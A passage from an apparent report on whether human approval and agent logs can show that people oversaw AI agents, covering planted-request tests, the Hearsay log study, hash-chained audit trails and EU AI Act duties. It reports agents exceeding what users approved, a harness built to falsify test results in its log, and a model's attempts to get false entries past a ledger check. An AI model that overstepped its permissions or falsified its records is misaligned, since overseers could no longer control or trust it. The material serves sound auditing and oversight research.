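When h is small, a hardly affects the result. Reviewers who spotted no bad requests, but refused 3% of all requests at random, would match Anthropic's 97% approval rate. If 3% of requests were bad, reviewers who refused all of those and nothing else would match it too.

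An auditor who checked 50 of the 988 approvals at random would have only about a one in three chance of picking even one harmful approval, and would then have to recognize it from the log.

### Planting requests with known answers

A better test is to plant harmful requests among the real ones and count how many the reviewers refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

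Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. That could explain a low rate throughout, but it doesn't easily explain the fall. (The testers who saw 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, though.)

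The figures also suggest that a person would have added little to the automatic check, since the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. In an earlier test, according to Anthropic, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A lawyer would make the same mistake by treating one narrow approval as consent to everything that followed.

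An organisation could use planted requests to estimate how much harm gets past its reviewers. Suppose the company in the example plants 50 harmful requests and its reviewers refuse 30 of them, or 60%. They also refuse 12 real requests that turn out to have been harmful. If they catch real harm at the same rate, there were about 20 harmful requests, so about eight got through. In general, if reviewers refuse r harmful requests and catch a share c of the planted ones, the number they missed is about

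r(1 − c) / c

This estimate is rough, because with only 50 planted requests the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 72%. It also doesn't show which eight approvals were harmful. But it would be much better evidence that people review the agent's actions than another 10,000 approvals would be. The company should also count how many harmless requests its reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted request.

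The method works only if the planted requests are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognize planted requests that arrive every Monday, mention a customer who doesn't exist, or have nothing to do with the agent's current task. Reviewers may also warn each other. They could then refuse every test and approve everything else, so the catch rate would rise while real review got worse. One sign would be a high catch rate for reused test requests and a low one for new ones.

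Managers could also rig the test by planting only absurd requests, such as deleting the whole customer database, or by announcing it in advance. The test would be harder to rig if someone outside the team adapted the requests from real incidents and planted them at random times. A court would want to see the requests as well as the score.

Planted requests must be harmless if someone approves them. The stored log must also label them as tests, with the label hidden from reviewers. Without the label, someone investigating an accident might mistake a test for a real approval.

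### Should people approve plans instead?

People might have more reason to read approval requests if they received fewer of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This is fairly good evidence that people pay attention to plans, but weaker evidence that they catch more harm. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they would rather build the feature another way.

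The user can also review the agent's work in one batch at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user sees which files changed, which is easier to judge than a list of commands. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes still needed the user's approval, but the user would have had to notice the problem. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

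A final review comes too late for some actions, such as reading a password or sending a payment, because they can't be undone. YoloFS therefore still asks for approval before the agent reads sensitive files. An early mistake can also spoil later work that depends on it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. Approving a long batch also has the same problem as Cigna's sign-offs, because one click might cover 200 changed files.

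Plans have the opposite weakness, since people approve them before anyone knows exactly what the agent will do. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, but the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. If the user had approved a plan with the same wording, the approval would not show which copies they had agreed to delete.

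A sensible compromise would be for the user to approve a plan, have the agent stop for approval again before doing anything irreversible, and review the changes at the end. This could also produce better evidence than approving each command separately, provided the organisation keeps the exact text of the plan. If the agent deletes a shared branch and the plan mentioned only local ones, a court can see that nobody approved the deletion. If the user had clicked "yes" to every command, the deletion would have the same recorded approval as every other command.

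## Who writes an AI agent's log

Saving the exact text of a plan would help a court, but that text would usually come from the harness's log, as would the records of the user's click and everything the agent did next. If the company in the dispute runs the harness, the log is the company's own account of its conduct. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who was not there could check such an account.

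SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, leaves some of a model's replies out of its record. It accepts one tool call per turn, so if a reply contains three, SWE-agent rejects it and prompts the model for just one. It records neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, it dropped replies for this reason or because it rejected a call's arguments. Nobody had tampered with those records, and nothing in them looks wrong. The rejected calls never ran, but an investigator might still want to know what the agent had tried to do.

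Such gaps were much rarer in other harnesses. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

### Can a careful reader check the log?

Dai and colleagues examined the code of 16 agent frameworks, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. They found none. Three frameworks kept a log that allows only additions, but the software that ran the agent also wrote the log. The other 13 had no such log. An AI model made these judgements, and a second vendor's model gave the same result for 15 of the 16 and partial credit for the last. No person checked this part of the audit. The audit covered only the frameworks, and a company may have other records, such as those from its mail system.

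The researchers then had five harnesses each run 14 programming tasks twice, which produced 140 records. Three AI models and a group of volunteers read the records and tried to name the fault the agent had been working on. For a separate test, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one item in each copy.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called a genuine record altered |
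|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful, since models that saw only the final code identified the fault at most 17% of the time. But readers were poor at noticing alterations. Gemini caught the most, but it also flagged two in five genuine records. Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from genuine ones, but it missed half of the alterations.

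The researchers refined the alterations until another model, shown both copies side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Readers would probably catch clumsier forgeries more often. But half of the copies in this test were altered, and the share among real logs is presumably smaller. If 50 of 1,000 logs were altered, Sonnet 5 would flag about 25 of them and about 48 genuine ones, so roughly two thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

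The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label where each came from. By a mechanical count, 69%, 41% and 48% of the three models' quotations came from something other than the agent's own words. According to the models' labels, those shares were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher. A lawyer who asks an AI model to summarize an agent's log could therefore get a summary that presents the agent's statement that "the tests pass" as an established fact.

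### Adding a second record

A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues set up separate software at both points to keep a ledger, a second record of the run. One part logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged which programs started and which files changed. A script then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appeared only in the ledger was an omission from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record was an invention or a change.

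On records from a second model, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. Its false alarms were harder to judge because they depended on a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. The script flagged 37 of 115 genuine records with the exemptions chosen in advance, and one after the researchers had read the records and added more exemptions.

In a fairer test, the researchers used a third model and set every rule before the first run. The script found 64 of 66 alterations. It wrongly flagged none of the 84 genuine records, but in 15 of them it reported real omissions by SWE-agent.

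Giving the AI readers the ledger hardly changed how often they named the fault. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the ledger helped the readers notice alterations. The improvement came from comparing two records automatically, so a lawyer who obtains both logs should probably have software match them line by line before anyone reads them.

The researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get false entries past the check. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. A one-line fix blocked the repeated sentences, but it also flagged two of 21 genuine records from one harness.

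They also built a harness that falsified its own record and changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result. The log of programs revealed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it stored the test program's exit code.

These results depend on whoever runs the ledger being honest. If one company runs both the harness and the ledger, the ledger is independent of the harness but not of the company. The model's provider may hold a better record. For the runs with the third model, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, which matched the ledger exactly. Someone suing a hospital over its agent could subpoena such copies if the provider still had them, but they would be less helpful in a suit against the provider itself.

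The ledger has a more basic gap when it comes to human-in-the-loop claims. A person's click passes between the person and the harness, and the ledger recorded neither the screen nor the mouse. The experiment also didn't involve approvals, because the researchers had answered every confirmation in advance. A ledger like this can show what an agent did, but a company would need another record to show that someone had allowed it.

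### What hash chains and signatures protect

Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. Most rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. Changing even one character of the data gives a different hash. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for agents, sets out the usual steps:

1. Put the previous entry into a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same hash.
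2. Calculate its hash.
3. Store that hash in the new entry.
4. To check the log later, recalculate every hash and compare it with the stored one.

In symbols, if rₙ₋₁ is the whole previous entry and H is the hash function, entry n stores

hₙ = H(rₙ₋₁)

Each entry stores a hash of the previous entry, including the hash stored there, so each hash depends on everything before it. Suppose entry 2 records that a manager refused an email, and someone changes "refused" to "approved". The hash stored in entry 3 no longer matches entry 2, and the check fails.

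But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the hashes in entries 3 to 100, and the check will pass again. To prevent this, someone else has to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent hash. If a company sent its latest hash to an outside service every hour, it could secretly rewrite only the entries logged since the last checkpoint.

A digital signature adds evidence of who produced an entry. The signer uses a private key to create a code, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the entry. In Sharif's format, the private key belongs to the agent. If the company running the agent can use that key, it can rewrite an entry and sign it again, so the signature protects the log better against outsiders than against the company.

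In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who both work for the software company JFrog, acknowledge a related limit of their own signed format: a valid signature doesn't show that a record includes every relevant fact or that its contents are true. In their sample record, the person accountable for the work is also its only reviewer, and the signature would be just as valid if she had reviewed nothing.

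Dai and colleagues tested this weakness by adding a hash chain to aider, another programming harness, and making aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The outside ledger exposed all 28 false records, but the chain passed them because nobody had changed an entry after aider wrote it.

| What happened | Hash chain alone | Chain with an outside checkpoint | Comparison with an independent record |
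|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited one old entry | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it if both records cover the event |
| Someone rewrote the whole log | Misses it | Detects changes made to entries before the checkpoint | Detects it if both records cover the event |
| The harness wrote a false entry | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if both records cover the event |
| The harness never wrote the entry | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the other record covers the event |

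Numbering the entries does not solve the last problem if the harness issues the numbers, because it can leave out an event and give the next number to the next event it records. Something other than the harness has to issue them, as the glucose meters could have done at Bridgend.

Tamper evidence is still worth having because it makes later editing harder, which matters a lot once a company learns that someone may sue. It also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

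### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm making this statement about an agent that summarizes documents and emails them. Nobody can check the statement, because it does not specify a period, define approval or identify the records to check it against. Zhao rewrites it as a claim that in March 2026, every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Before the agent sends such an email, P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant, which is a recorded permission that names the recipient and includes the attachment's hash. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

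The new claim is much easier to check but much narrower. An agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email, and the claim would still be true because there was no attachment. A firm could deliberately limit its claim to the actions it controls best. Customers who relied on the original claim would want a court to judge the firm by it, as Robin Baker wanted the court to judge Arbor by its commercials.

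An auditor would compare three logs.

| Log | Who writes it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | The emails the agent recorded sending, with their recipients and attachments |
| Grant log | An authorization server, which issues permissions | What a signed-in user approved, and when |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through | The emails that left the firm |

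An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence covers every relevant email and each one complied. It is contradicted if the records establish that at least one did not. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should identify the missing record. Zhao applies these rules to five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
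| B | For one email, all three logs agree, with approval at 10:02:11 and delivery at 10:02:15 | That email complied, but the others still need checking |
| C | The user confirmed an email in the agent's chat window, but a complete grant log has no grant for it | The claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent log shows no grant for an email, and the firm lost that hour of the grant log while moving its storage | Undecidable for that email |
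| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account and there is no grant for the fourth | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the account |

State C is the most debatable. The firm could reply that its original statement was true because a person approved the email by confirming it in the chat. But the agent's own interface recorded that confirmation, and P-7 requires a grant from a separate system. A court might find that the firm broke its policy and still accept the confirmation as some evidence that a person agreed. Neither a confirmation nor a grant would show whether that person had read the request.

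The verdict in State C also depends on a missing entry. If the authorization server sometimes lost grants, as the hospital's system lost glucose results, the email might have had a grant after all.

In State D, an auditor can report "undecidable", but a court has to decide the case. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses, usually the person suing. The firm could therefore benefit from losing its own log, unless the judge allowed an adverse inference or another penalty for spoliation.

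### Why the firm's own log isn't enough

Zhao proves that the agent's log can never support the claim on its own. Suppose the log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any fixed rule for reading it must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, which leaves "undecidable". A hash chain or signature would not help, because it would verify in both cases.

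The proof assumes that the team running the agent can omit actions from its log but never invents them, although the aider test shows that a harness can produce fabricated entries. It also assumes that independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team cannot alter those systems' logs. Finally, it assumes that an approval under someone's account came from that person, which is doubtful wherever staff share passwords.

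Zhao also counts the mail gateway and the authorization server as independent because other teams in the firm run them. That is reasonable for an internal audit, but if a customer sues the firm, one party to the case controls all three logs. An outside email host or the recipient's mail system would be more independent.

The result is about certainty, and a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not. A jury could reasonably trust a log from a harness with a good record, even though nobody can rule out an omission. Zhao sets aside sampling, which auditors use to deal with this kind of doubt. If the agent's log omits a share p of emails, the chance that n emails picked at random from the gateway all appear in it is

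(1 − p)ⁿ

If the log omitted 1% of emails, an auditor who checked a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of finding them all in the log. An auditor who did find all 300 could therefore be fairly confident that the log omitted less than 1% of emails. This would be good evidence for the firm, but the auditor would still need the gateway's log.

Zhao recommends that the gateway itself check for a grant before it delivers an email. The gateway would block any email without one, so delivery would be evidence of approval, provided nothing could bypass the gateway. This is similar to letting only nurses' accounts clear a flagged answer.

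Zhao has not tested the method on real records. The chapter draws on legislation, auditing standards and technical research but cites no court ruling on an agent's log, so it offers little guidance on how judges would treat these arguments.

### The EU's logging and oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. An ordinary email agent might not count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the text as amended in July 2026.

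| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically, including those relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation | The exact events and fields for most systems, who writes the log, and whether it must be tamper-evident |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it | Which records would prove this |
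| 26 | Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep logs under their control for at least six months | Whether they must record each review |

Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for the companies that provide the systems. Many disputes last longer than that. Vargas's log was almost seven years old when a court ordered the hospital to produce it. The words "under their control" also matter, because an organisation that rents an agent may have as little access to the agent's logs as Dr. Chung had to CureMD's.

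The act is much more specific about logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, which must identify the people who verified the results. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The act does not require a reviewer's name in the logs of other high-risk systems.

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can satisfy the recording duty without showing that oversight was possible, because a list of completed actions does not show whether anyone had the authority and time to stop any of them. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether richer records help experts answer such questions better, but has not reported results.

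Companies also need evidence from outside the log. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart is not enough to prove oversight. It recommends documenting who the reviewer is, what that person may decide and what should trigger an intervention.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moved the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028. One reason, according to the regulation, was a delay in preparing the technical standards that companies would follow.

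Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. A company could therefore release an agent in November 2027 and avoid the logging duty until it changed the design significantly. That may happen soon, since companies update their agents often.

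### Draft logging standards

Standards could fill some of these gaps, but the main standards were still unfinished in September 2026. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft, and that prEN 18229-1, a European one, was awaiting approval.

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has drafted rules on agents' identities and permissions. Zhao notes that the draft requires tamper-evident records and would not treat a click in the agent's interface as authorization by itself. But the draft's minimum log fields include the requested action without details such as an email's recipient, so they would not show whether the agent had permission to email that address.

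Sharif's format is an individual proposal, and its first version was due to expire on September 29, 2026. It stores a hash of each tool call's details instead of the details. This protects privacy. Someone with the original email could confirm that it matches the hash, but nobody could work out the recipient from the hash alone. The format has no separate entry type for a person's approval, though it has one for referring a decision to a human and an optional field for a human override.

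The proposal also states that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognized standards or common specifications. The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces contains no such requirement, so a vendor that advertises a log in this format as "Article 12 compliant" would not be promising that it meets those standards or specifications, though a buyer might think so.
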